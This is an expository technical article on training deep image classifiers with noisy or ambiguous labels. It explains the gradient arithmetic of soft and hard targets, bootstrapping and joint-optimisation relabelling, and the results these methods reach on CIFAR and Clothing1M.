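# Training deep classifiers on noisy or ambiguous labels by relabelling, and the risk of self-confirmation

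## Labels, label noise and what relabelling does

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers. It usually learns from examples to which a person or an automatic process has attached a class name, called the given label. Some given labels are wrong, and some inputs fit more than one class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites label error rates between 8.0% and 38.5% in real-world datasets.

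Relabelling methods change the labels a network trains on, usually with the help of the network's own predictions. This can repair a dataset that is too expensive to check by hand. It also risks self-confirmation (most papers call it confirmation bias), in which a mistaken prediction becomes a training target and the network learns to repeat the mistake with more confidence.

### Predictions, targets and the gradient

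For each input, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which yields probabilities that add to one. Training compares these probabilities, p, with a target, t. A hard target puts 1 on a single class and 0 on the rest, while a soft target spreads the probability over several classes.

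The usual measure of mismatch between the target t and the predicted probabilities p is the cross-entropy loss, L = −Σ t(k) log p(k), summed over the classes k. With a hard target, the loss is just the negative logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. It keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so training pushes the network towards ever greater certainty. With a soft target, the loss is smallest when p equals t, so a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog trains the network to give cat a probability of 0.7 and no higher.

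Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps. If z(k) is the logit of class k, then log p(k) = z(k) − log Σ exp z(j). Because the target sums to one, the loss becomes −Σ t(k) z(k) + log Σ exp z(j), and its derivative with respect to z(k) is p(k) − t(k), the prediction minus the target. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) points out that a wrong label affects the gradient only through this difference.

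Every relabelling method is a rule for choosing the target t. If a photograph of a cat is labelled dog and the network predicts cat 0.7 and dog 0.3, the difference (prediction minus target) is +0.7 for cat and −0.7 for dog. Gradient descent therefore lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit, which makes the network worse. Correcting the label to cat changes the differences to −0.3 and +0.3, so the logits move the other way. With a soft target of one half each, the logits still move towards dog, but the difference is only 0.2 in size. If the target equals the prediction, the difference is zero and the network learns nothing from the example at that step.

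### Annotator error and class overlap

The correct target depends on why the labels are doubtful. A hundred annotators might label two photographs and split the same way on both, with eighty writing "cat" and twenty writing "dog". The first photograph plainly shows a cat, but the annotators are careless one time in five. This is annotator error, and the correct target is cat with probability 1. The second photograph is a blur, and four in five of the animals that could have produced it are cats. This is class overlap, and the correct target is the class posterior, the probability of each class given the input, which is 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. Because the counts are identical, telling the two cases apart takes further evidence, such as the same annotators' record on other images.

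*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) criticises machine-learning research for commonly treating all disagreement between annotators as noise. Its statistical model splits disagreement into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of each annotator, and momentary slips. In the paper's examples, two annotators both struggle with an ambiguous claim about coffee and depression, one who lacks medical knowledge is consistently wrong about vitamin D, and one gives different answers about Venus on different occasions. The paper also allows for tasks, such as detecting hate speech, in which the true label may differ from one annotator to the next. Much work on noisy labels excludes such cases. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), for instance, assumes one correct hard label per image and treats learning from ambiguous labels as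 a separate problem.

Researchers describe annotator error with a transition matrix, T, in which the entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i receives the given label j. Song and colleagues distinguish the main patterns:

- Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly. At a noise rate of 40% with ten classes, each of the nine wrong labels has a probability of about 4.4%.
- Asymmetric noise favours particular confusions, such as dog with cat over dog with fish.
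- Instance-dependent noise varies with the input itself, so that two photographs of dogs may have different chances of a wrong label.

A quoted noise rate can differ from the share of labels that are wrong. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) corrupts a label by drawing a class at random from the whole list, which sometimes returns the true class. With ten classes, a 40% corruption rate therefore leaves about 36% of labels wrong. For asymmetric noise, *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues, 2018) relabels some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes and some deer as horses, and swaps some cat and dog labels.

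Error and overlap also interact. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.55 and a dog with probability 0.45, and that annotators mistake a fifth of cats for dogs but never mistake dogs for cats. The given label is then dog with probability 0.45 + 0.11 = 0.56, so the most common label is the less likely class. The same annotators would usually label a clear picture of a cat correctly. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that noise is generally most likely to make a less likely class the most common label when the input is ambiguous.

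### The benchmark datasets

Studies in this literature often use the same few image collections. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 finer classes. People have checked the great majority of their labels, so experimenters usually add artificial noise at a chosen rate and treat the original labels as correct.

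Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, replaced the artificial noise with human mistakes. They created CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the training images again, with three workers per image for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, built Clothing1M from a million clothing photographs on shopping websites and took the labels from keywords in the sellers' text. They also corrected about 72,000 further labels by hand.

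| Label set | Classes | Origin of the given label | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 10 | Majority vote of three workers | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | One worker's answer | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 10 | A wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N coarse | 20 | One worker's answer | 25.60% |
| CIFAR-100N fine | 100 | One worker's answer | 40.20% |
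| Clothing1M | 14 | Sellers' keywords | 38.46% |

Human label noise was instance-dependent. Wei and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 images of each true class into five clusters by visual similarity and found that the pattern of mistakes differed between clusters far more than chance would explain. An ordinary network trained on the Worst labels reached 77.69% test accuracy, nine percentage points below the same network trained on artificial labels with the same transition matrix. On CIFAR-100 the gap was only 1.2 points. Xiao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in clothing images, where the hoodies that sellers listed as windbreakers or jackets tended to look alike.

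"Wrong" in the table means different from the reference label, and some of those differences are not mistakes. For example, several CIFAR-100 images with the official label "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and the workers tended to answer "man".

### Early learning and memorisation

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label, unrelated to its content. Inception, a standard image-recognition network, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On the test set it scored 9.78%, about what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, but test error rose steadily towards 90%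 as the noise increased.

The finding undermined some theories of why networks work on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book-length account from 2026, gives the current interpretation, which is that the experiment shows that a network's architecture cannot by itself explain good generalisation, not that deep networks fail to generalise. The finding also means that a network trained for long enough on fixed, noisy labels will reproduce their errors.

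A deep network does not learn everything at the same pace, however, and relabelling relies on this. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then declined as they fitted the noise. In another experiment, they trained a small network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty, which suggests that the early successes come from patterns that many examples share.

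The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives an intuitive reason. Early in training, correctly labelled images of a class push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. Wrong labels push in inconsistent directions and largely cancel out. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear model in 2020.

When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were flipped at random, a 34-layer network first learned to predict the true class for many of the mislabelled images, and only later switched to the wrong labels. Researchers call the first phase early learning and the second memorisation. In the period between them, the network's prediction is often a better label than the given one.

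How well a network's early predictions can correct wrong labels depends on the noise. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise human errors more readily than artificial ones at the same noise rate, which they attributed to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. The network may well make the same mistake as the annotator on such an image, in which case its early prediction won't correct the label.

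### The ideal target and the double-counting problem

A prediction and a given label are both evidence about the true class, and Bayes' rule combines them. Suppose that p(k) is a sound estimate of the class posterior from the image alone, and that T holds the annotators' true error rates. The probability that the image belongs to class k and that the annotator writes label g is then p(k) × T(k, g). Dividing by the total over all classes gives the probability of class k once the label is in hand:

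q(k) = p(k) × T(k, g) / Σ p(j) × T(j, g)

In the earlier example, the network predicts cat 0.7 and dog 0.3 for an image labelled dog. If annotators are right 80% of the time for both animals, the product is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for cat and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for dog. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives a posterior of 0.37 for cat and 0.63 for dog. The label makes dog the more likely class, but cat keeps a substantial probability. If the network had predicted 0.9 for cat, cat would have remained more likely, at 0.69.

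Xiao and colleagues trained on targets of this kind. For one photograph that the seller had labelled "windbreaker", their network gave "down coat" a probability of 94%, and the resulting target put 75% on down coat and 11% on windbreaker. They used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing such posteriors with the current network and training the network towards them. Goldberger and Ben-Reuven (2017) optimise the same kind of objective in *Training Deep Neural-Networks Using a Noise Adaptation Layer* by adding a layer that converts probabilities of true classes into probabilities of given labels.

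If the network learns the posterior for this one image, its new prediction, cat 0.37, already reflects the label, and applying the rule again counts that label twice. Multiplying by the same error rates a second time lowers the probability of cat to 0.13, and a third time to 0.04. The odds of cat against dog go from 7:3 to 7:12, then 7:48, then 7:192, shrinking by a factor of four at each pass. The last figure would be justified if three independent annotators had all written "dog", but this image has only one label from one annotator.

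Updating predictions with Bayes' rule leaves their average unchanged. Suppose 70% of a large group of similar images are cats, the rest are dogs, and 20% of the labels are flipped. Then 62% of the images will be labelled cat and 38% dog. The posterior probability of cat is 0.90 for the first group and 0.37 for the second, which averages to 0.7 over all the images. A network that must give similar images similar predictions will therefore stay near 0.7, but one that can fit each image separately can move each prediction towards 0 or 1, depending on the label.

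Feng and colleagues tested forward correction, which trains on the loss −log Σ p(k) × T(k, g), and gave it the exact transition matrix. Differentiating that loss gives p(k) − q(k), so the method in effect trains towards the Bayes target and recomputes it at every step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose early, then fell during long training to the level of a network with no correction. In their analysis of an idealised dataset with exactly one label per input, the loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to have produced that label, which in the example is dog. Real networks share weights across images and may not reach this extreme, but the experiment shows that knowing the exact error rates does not prevent the decline in accuracy.

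The same arithmetic can entrench a wrong prediction. Suppose the image is really a dog, and a training rule counts the network's prediction of 0.7 for cat twice, as if it were two independent pieces of evidence. Multiplying the prediction by itself and normalising raises cat to 0.84, and repeating this with the result raises it to 0.97, although no new evidence has been added. A hard pseudo-label, a target that assigns all the probability to the class the network rates most likely, raises it to 1 in a single step.

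Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe the result of self-confirmation as a model that grows more confident in its incorrect predictions and tends to resist new changes. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and soft pseudo-labels for the rest. The plain method had an error of 11.40%. Adding mixup, which discourages overconfidence by training on blends of two images and their targets, reduced the error to 7.16%. Mixup also helps ordinary training, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to reduced self-confirmation. With only 500 labelled images, the error was 32.10% even with mixup, and their remedy was to guarantee a minimum number of labelled images in every training batch. The unlabelled images had no given label to counteract a bad prediction, whereas every image in a mislabelled dataset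 has one, though it may be unreliable. The designer of a relabelling method has to choose how much weight to leave on that label.

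## Mixing the given label with the model's prediction: bootstrapping (2014)

The simplest way to set that weight is to fix one value in advance for every example. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, blended each given label with the network's current prediction:

t(k) = β y(k) + (1 − β) p(k)

Here y(k) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. This formula gives the target for soft bootstrapping. Hard bootstrapping replaces p with a hard pseudo-label, h, which is 1 for the class with the highest predicted probability and 0 for the rest. In the earlier example, the network predicts cat 0.7 and dog 0.3 for a photograph labelled dog. With β = 0.8, the soft target is dog 0.86 and cat 0.14, and the hard target is dog 0.8 and cat 0.2. The method computes new targets for every training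 batch.

Reed and colleagues reasoned that a network's predictions deserve more trust as it improves, and that cleaner targets would then improve it further. They also warned that too much scepticism about the labels "carries the risk of ending up with a delusional agent".

Bootstrapping takes its name and idea from an older method for telling apart the senses of a word. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, collected 7,538 unlabelled occurrences of the word "plant". He labelled the 82 that appeared with "life" as living plants and the 106 that appeared with "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabelled. A classifier trained on these few examples learned further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment". Yarowsky added the occurrences it classified with high confidence to the training set, retrained it, and repeated the cycle. Across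 twelve ambiguous words, starting from two clue words each, the procedure reached an average accuracy of 90.6%. With clues from dictionary definitions, and a rule that a word tends to keep one sense within a document, it reached 96.5%. The same type of classifier, trained on hand-labelled examples and used without the document rule, scored 96.1%.

Yarowsky's procedure could recover from early mistakes because it removed examples from the training set once the classifier's confidence in them fell below a threshold. Most sentences contain several clues to a word's sense, so other clues could eventually outweigh a misleading one. Some strong clues could still "become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". To correct this, Yarowsky widened the window of surrounding words during training and randomly varied the threshold.

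### Soft targets and entropy

The effect of soft bootstrapping depends on a detail of the implementation, namely whether the software treats the target as a constant when it computes the gradient. If it does, the gradient is still the prediction minus the target:

p(k) − β y(k) − (1 − β) p(k) = β [p(k) − y(k)]

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by β. The prediction's contribution to the target cancels out, so the network still moves towards the given label, but more slowly. In the example, the difference on the dog logit shrinks from −0.7 to −0.56 at β = 0.8 but stays negative. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran this version as a control in *Temporal Calibrated Regularization for Robust Noisy Label Learning*, using CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. It improved accuracy only slightly, and they concluded that it merely reduces the learning rate.

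The other possibility is to let the gradient flow through the target as well. The loss then splits into two parts:

L = −β Σ y(k) log p(k) + (1 − β) H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. For two classes it is highest at 0.5 each and falls to zero when one class has all the probability. Its derivative with respect to the logit z(k) is −p(k) [log p(k) + H]. For cat 0.7 and dog 0.3, H is 0.61 and the derivatives are −0.18 for cat and +0.18 for dog, so gradient descent raises the cat logit. If the prediction were dog 0.7, it would raise the dog logit by the same amount. The entropy term therefore increases confidence in whichever class is ahead, whether or not that class is right.

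Reed and colleagues had this second version in mind, since they describe soft bootstrapping as equivalent to minimum-entropy regularisation. Grandvalet and Bengio introduced that technique in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004) to use unlabelled data. It relies on the "cluster assumption", roughly that examples of each class form a group with few examples near the border, so a confident prediction is usually possible. Where classes overlap, the assumption fails and the entropy term pushes the network away from the correct probabilities. The technique was still in use in 2025, when *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* added the same entropy term to a loss with soft labels.

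Reed and colleagues set β to 0.95 for soft bootstrapping, which makes the entropy term very weak. In the example, the label lowers the cat logit with a force of 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, while the entropy term raises it with a force of 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009. With two classes and a single example, the entropy term can stop the model from memorising a contrary label only if β is below about 0.22.

### Hard targets on a single example

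A hard pseudo-label is a constant between changes of the leading class, so the question of gradient flow does not arise. The gradient is

β [p(k) − y(k)] + (1 − β) [p(k) − h(k)]

The first term pulls towards the given label and the second towards the leading class. Suppose the network can fit the photograph labelled dog without affecting its predictions for any other image. With β = 0.8, the target is dog 0.8 and cat 0.2, and the prediction starts to move towards it from dog 0.3. When dog passes 0.5, it becomes the leading class, so the pseudo-label switches from cat to dog and the target becomes 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for dog. The network then memorises the label, which its original prediction slowed but didn't prevent.

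With β = 0.4, the target is dog 0.4 and cat 0.6. The prediction for cat drifts down from 0.7 to 0.6 and stops there, so cat remains the top prediction. That is a good result if the photograph shows a cat. If it shows a dog, the label was right and the network has kept its mistake. The network ends up predicting the label if β is above one half and keeps its first guess if β is below one half, regardless of which is correct.

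### How other examples correct a label

The evidence that a label is wrong has to come from other images. Reed and colleagues call a prediction consistent if the network makes the same prediction for similar inputs, and they expected wrong labels to stand out as inconsistent. However, their loss never compares two images, so similar images affect one another only through the network's shared weights.

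Suppose a hundred similar photographs all show cats, but eighty are labelled cat and twenty dog, and the network must give all hundred the same prediction. Ordinary training settles on a probability of 0.80 for cat, the average of the labels. In hard bootstrapping with β = 0.8, once the network favours cat, the target probability for cat is 1.0 for the eighty correctly labelled photographs and 0.2 for the other twenty, which averages 0.84. The correct labels lead the network to favour cat, and the pseudo-labels then strengthen that preference.

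The same thing happens when the labels are not mistakes. If the photographs are too blurry to tell apart and four in five show cats, the correct prediction is 0.80, but bootstrapping moves the network's prediction to 0.84. Bootstrapping also reinforces wrong labels when they are the majority. If 56% of the labels are "dog", as in the earlier example of an ambiguous image with careless annotators, the average target for dog rises to 0.65.

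A low β makes early mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the network at first rates all hundred photographs as dogs, although eighty are labelled cat. With β = 0.8, the average target for cat is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the network switches to predicting cat. With β = 0.4, the average target is only 0.32, and the network keeps predicting dog. In this two-class case, the network corrects a wrong first guess only if β times the share of correct labels exceeds one half. This is impossible when β is one half or less, even if every label is right.

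A β above one half lets the network memorise wrong labels once it can fit images individually, but a β below one half can lock in the network's initial predictions. One way to ease this trade-off is to start from a network that is already fairly good, and Reed and colleagues did start from networks trained in the ordinary way. They also suggested varying β during training, but left that to future work. *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (2022) instead replaces the network's own prediction with one based on similar images.

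### The original experiments

Reed and colleagues first tested the method on the MNIST digits. They fixed a permutation of the ten labels and applied it to each training example's label with a chosen probability, so a given digit was always mislabelled as the same other digit. The network had two hidden layers of 500 and 300 units. The best values of β were 0.8 for hard bootstrapping and 0.95 for soft. Hard bootstrapping was far more accurate than ordinary training on the corrupted labels. Soft bootstrapping helped somewhat at high noise but was only slightly better than ordinary training overall, as its weak entropy term would suggest.

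Hard bootstrapping, which needs no model of how the errors arise, nearly matched a more complex method in the same paper. That method learns a transition matrix and also trains the network to reconstruct the input from its predicted class.

The second test used the Toronto Faces Database, in which 4,178 of 112,234 images have one of seven emotion labels. People may disagree about the emotion on a face, so this tested subjective labels without artificial noise. Ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, soft bootstrapping 85.6%, and both hard bootstrapping and the reconstruction method 86.8%. Accuracy measures agreement with a single emotion label, so the gain of 1.5 points does not show that the network learned how likely each emotion was on an ambiguous face.

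The largest gain came in detecting people in photographs, where the main problem was missing labels. Annotators had drawn boxes around some people and overlooked others. The detector gives each candidate location a confidence score, and ordinary training penalises a high score on an unmarked person. If two people appear in a photograph and only one has a box, the network has to learn some spurious difference between them. Bootstrapping reduces the penalty by mixing the network's own score into the target.

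Average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds objects without false alarms, rose from 30.9% to 43.6% with soft bootstrapping and to 44.6% with hard bootstrapping. At a setting where 60% of detections were correct, hard bootstrapping raised the share of people found from 14.3% to 43.9%. But an existing rule of thumb, dropping the four most confident locations in each image from the loss, reached 44.1% average precision. Most of the improvement could therefore be achieved by not training on the suspect labels.

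On the harder task of detecting 200 kinds of object, the gain was small. Hard bootstrapping raised mean average precision from 39.8% to 40.3% when applied to the part of the system that proposes locations. Applying it to the classifier alone gave 40.0%, and applying it to both gave no more than 40.3%.

### Later tests at high noise

A large fixed β turned out to be a weak correction for deeper networks trained for longer. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Reed and colleagues' β values, 0.8 for hard bootstrapping and 0.95 for soft. They corrupted labels as Zhang and colleagues did, so an 80% corruption rate left about 72% of them wrong. By the end of training, both versions had about the same accuracy as a network with no correction.

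| Labels replaced at random | Ordinary training | Soft bootstrapping | Hard bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| 50% | 55.9% | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 25.7% |

At the 80% rate, all three networks had reached about 68% accuracy before they memorised the wrong labels. In a longer run of 300 epochs, or passes through the data, Arazo and colleagues switched bootstrapping on only at epoch 105, when the predictions should have been more reliable. Final accuracy was 26.8%, against 26.3% for ordinary training. Starting with better predictions could not make up for the small weight they received. Their own remedy weights each image separately, according to how suspect its label looks.

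Lower values of β can work, but they are hard to choose. Wu and colleagues tried ten values from 1.0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with 40% symmetric or asymmetric noise. Soft and hard bootstrapping both performed well only at particular values, and results became fragile when β was small. Their explanation matches the conflict described above, in which the method must resist wrong labels late in training without preventing the network from learning at the start.

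Noise that depends on the image is harder still, because similar images may share the same wrong label. Wang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model*, grouped CIFAR-10 images by visual similarity and gave every image in a group the group's most common label. This left 65.75% of the labels correct. A network trained with bootstrapping reached 66.24% test accuracy, barely better than the labels. Their own method was the best of the seven they compared but reached only 69.82%, so this noise was hard for the other methods too. On Clothing1M, bootstrapping scored 67.55%, slightly below the 68.94% that Wu and colleagues quote for ordinary training, although the two figures come from different implementations.

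All three groups tested bootstrapping as a competitor to their own methods, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to tune. Still, the results at high noise agree with the arithmetic for a single image. Tanaka and colleagues had already traced the problem to the given labels, which stay in the targets until training ends, and replaced every label entirely.

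## Replacing every label with the model's own predictions: joint optimisation (2018)

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights and keeps the labels fixed. Tanaka and colleagues' method, joint optimisation, adjusts both to minimise the loss. The network uses the given labels only in the first part of training. After that, its own predictions replace every label, including the correct ones.

A network can memorise wrong labels, so a low loss does not show that the labels are right. The method therefore depends on the learning rate, which sets the step size in gradient descent. Tanaka and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise at two learning rates. At 0.02, test accuracy was high early on, then fell as the network memorised wrong labels. At 0.2, it stayed high for all 120 epochs. In a longer run at the high rate, the training loss was higher when more labels were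 wrong. Once they lowered the rate, the loss fell almost to zero, even at 90% noise.

While the learning rate is high, wrong labels tend to keep a high loss, so changing labels to reduce the loss should tend to correct them. This was observed in experiments but not proved. A likely reason is that large steps keep disturbing the fine adjustments needed to fit one odd image, while patterns shared by thousands of images survive.

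### Alternating between weights and labels

On CIFAR-10, the relabelling stage lasts 200 epochs. The network trains on the given labels for the first 70. In each later epoch, the network trains on the current labels, and then the method holds the weights fixed and picks the labels that minimise the loss.

The loss between a label t and a prediction p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ t(k) log [t(k) / p(k)], which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the label. Its gradient is the usual p(k) − t(k) while the labels are fixed. While the weights are fixed, the loss is zero when t equals p, so the best soft label is the prediction itself. The best hard label is the class with the highest probability.

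In the earlier example, the photograph labelled dog would receive the new label cat 0.7, dog 0.3. From then on, the given labels affect the result only through what the network learned from them before the first relabelling.

The network therefore needs time to learn before the updates begin. With 70% symmetric noise, updating from the first epoch gave a validation accuracy of 38.0%, because an untrained network's predictions overwrote the information in the labels. Accuracy was 84.7% when updates started at epoch 50, 85.5% at epoch 70 and 86.1% at epoch 100. The exact epoch matters little among these later starts, because the high learning rate postpones memorisation.

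Predictions also fluctuate from one epoch to the next when the learning rate is high. The method therefore sets each label to the average of the network's predictions over the past ten epochs. Tanaka and colleagues compare this to combining the predictions of several networks. Averaging removes occasional mistakes but keeps those the network makes in every epoch.

Soft labels worked slightly better than hard ones. At 70% noise, the best hard-label version, which changed only the 500 most doubtful labels per epoch, ended with 85.9% of the labels correct, compared with 86.0% for the soft version. Networks trained on the hard and soft labels reached test accuracies of 85.7% and 86.0%, respectively.

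After relabelling, the method discards the network and trains a new one from scratch for 120 epochs on the final labels. The learning rate starts at 0.2 and drops by a factor of 10 after 40 epochs and again after 80. This schedule leads to memorisation on the original labels, but on the corrected labels test accuracy stayed high to the end. The new network starts without anything the first one memorised, but it still learns from any errors left in the labels.

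### Two degenerate solutions

Once the labels can change, a useless classifier can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, if the network predicted "cat" with certainty for every image and every label became "cat", the loss would be zero.

Soft labels create another problem. If every label equals the current prediction, the gradient is zero and learning stops, however poor the predictions are.

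Tanaka and colleagues added a term to the loss against each of these outcomes:

L = average of Σ t(k) log [t(k) / p(k)] + a Σ π(k) log [π(k) / m(k)] + b × average of H(p)

In the second term, π(k) is the class prior, the share of images that should belong to class k, and m(k) is the network's average predicted probability for that class. The term is zero when the two match for every class. Its derivative with respect to m(k) is −π(k) / m(k), so the push to raise m(k) grows without limit as m(k) approaches zero. With ten equally common classes, the push is ten times as strong for a class whose average prediction has dropped to 0.01 as for one at the correct level of 0.1. If the network assigned every image entirely to one class, the loss would be infinite.

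The third term is the entropy term from soft bootstrapping, which keeps the network learning by pushing each prediction towards its leading class, whether or not that class is correct. Suppose the network gives cat 0.7 and the label, its average prediction over the past ten epochs, gives cat 0.65. The first term pushes the cat logit down with a gradient of 0.05. With b = 0.8, the entropy term pushes it up with a gradient of 0.14, so the prediction climbs and the label follows a few epochs behind. In bootstrapping, the given label opposed this push, but after relabelling only the class prior and training on other images can.

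The two terms need to be balanced. At 70% noise, validation accuracy was 85.5% with b = 0.8 but 30.3% with b = 2. Arazo and colleagues later used the same loss with 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and tried b = 2 with different values of a, the weight on the class prior. The error was 23.40% with a = 2 but 83.96% with a = 0.1, close to the 90% error of a network that always predicts the same class.

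The class prior requires knowing how common each class is. For CIFAR-10, Tanaka and colleagues used equal shares, which is correct because the dataset was built with the same number of images in each class. Equal shares would do harm on a dataset with unequal classes. If 90 of 100 images show cats and 10 show dogs, perfect predictions incur a penalty of 0.51 under a prior of one half each, and the network can remove that penalty by labelling 40 of the cats as dogs.

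For Clothing1M, the class shares came from the given labels. These shares are always available, but asymmetric noise distorts them. For instance, if 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile", the share of trucks comes out too low.

The method also estimates m(k) from one training batch at a time, and Tanaka and colleagues warn that this fails with many classes or extreme imbalance. A batch of 128 images will almost always include all ten CIFAR-10 classes. With 100 equally common classes, a given class would be missing from about 28% of batches, and the penalty would still push the network to predict it.

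### Recovered labels and test accuracy

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, averaged over five runs. About a tenth of the randomly replaced labels are still correct. "Best" is the epoch with the highest validation accuracy.

| Labels replaced at random | Wrong at the start | Ordinary training, best epoch | Ordinary training, last epoch | Joint optimisation, last epoch | Labels correct after relabelling |
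|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 92.9% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 27% | 88.4% | 72.2% | 91.5% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 85.0% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 91.8% |
| 70% | 63% | 78.4% | 36.6% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

At the 70% noise rate, the method beat the best epoch of ordinary training by 7.6 points, so it did more than stop training at the right moment. It also raised the share of correct labels from about 37% to 86.4%. At the two highest noise rates, test accuracy is almost the same as the share of correct labels, which suggests that the second network mostly reproduces the errors in the labels it is trained on.

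Many of the remaining wrong labels had high probabilities. After relabelling at the 70% rate, 27,591 of the 45,000 training labels had a top probability above 0.99, and 97.5% of these were correct. Accuracy fell to 82.2% for labels between 0.95 and 0.99, and to 53.3% for those below 0.9. Soft labels therefore give less weight to doubtful corrections, but about 2,000 of the roughly 6,100 wrong labels had a top probability above 0.95.

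With 40% asymmetric noise, joint optimisation recovered 95.2% of the labels and reached 91.7% test accuracy. Forward correction, which had the exact transition matrix, reached 90.3% at its best epoch and 86.4% at the last. At 50% noise, the test accuracy of joint optimisation fell to 84.7%. Half of the cats are then labelled "dog" and half of the dogs "cat", so the labels hold no information about which is which.

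On Clothing1M, the network was pretrained on ImageNet, so relabelling began after the first of ten epochs and used the average of all past predictions. Test accuracy was 72.23%, against 69.15% for the best epoch of ordinary training and 66.76% for the last. Tanaka and colleagues gave only examples of relabelled images for this dataset, with no recovery rate. Among images relabelled from hoodie to T-shirt, changes with a probability of 0.9999 looked right and those below 0.3 looked wrong.

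### Wrong labels that are easy to fit

One experiment exposed a limit of the approach. Tanaka and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 images through a network trained on ImageNet, clustered the resulting features, and assigned labels from the clusters. Of these labels, 37.5% were wrong, a share between those produced by symmetric noise at the 30% and 50% rates.

The training loss on these labels was nevertheless lower than at the 30% rate, so the wrong labels lacked the high loss that normally marks them. Relabelling changed too few of them. Test accuracy was lower than with symmetric noise, even where the symmetric noise had made more labels wrong. Tanaka and colleagues explained that labels produced by one network are already optimised for another network, and concluded that optimised labels are not necessarily the best ones.

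Joint optimisation can correct errors that conflict with patterns a network learns readily, but not errors that follow such patterns. Human mistakes may often follow them, which could partly explain why the gain on Clothing1M was only about three points.

### The same method on unlabelled images

Arazo and colleagues applied the method to semi-supervised learning, in which a few images have trusted labels and the rest have none. They trained a network on the labelled images for ten epochs and used its predictions as the first soft pseudo-labels for the other images. They then replaced those pseudo-labels with new predictions after every epoch, while the labelled images kept their labels. The loss had the same class-prior and entropy terms.

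Self-confirmation is easier to study in this setting because every error in a pseudo-label comes from the network itself. To measure it, Arazo and colleagues averaged −(1/C) Σ log p(k), where C is the number of classes, over all the images that the network misclassified. With ten classes, this quantity is 2.30 for an evenly spread prediction and 4.15 when one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The average rose steeply during training, so the network was growing more certain of its mistakes.

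They tested two remedies, mixup and a minimum number of labelled images in each batch of 100. The table gives validation errors.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
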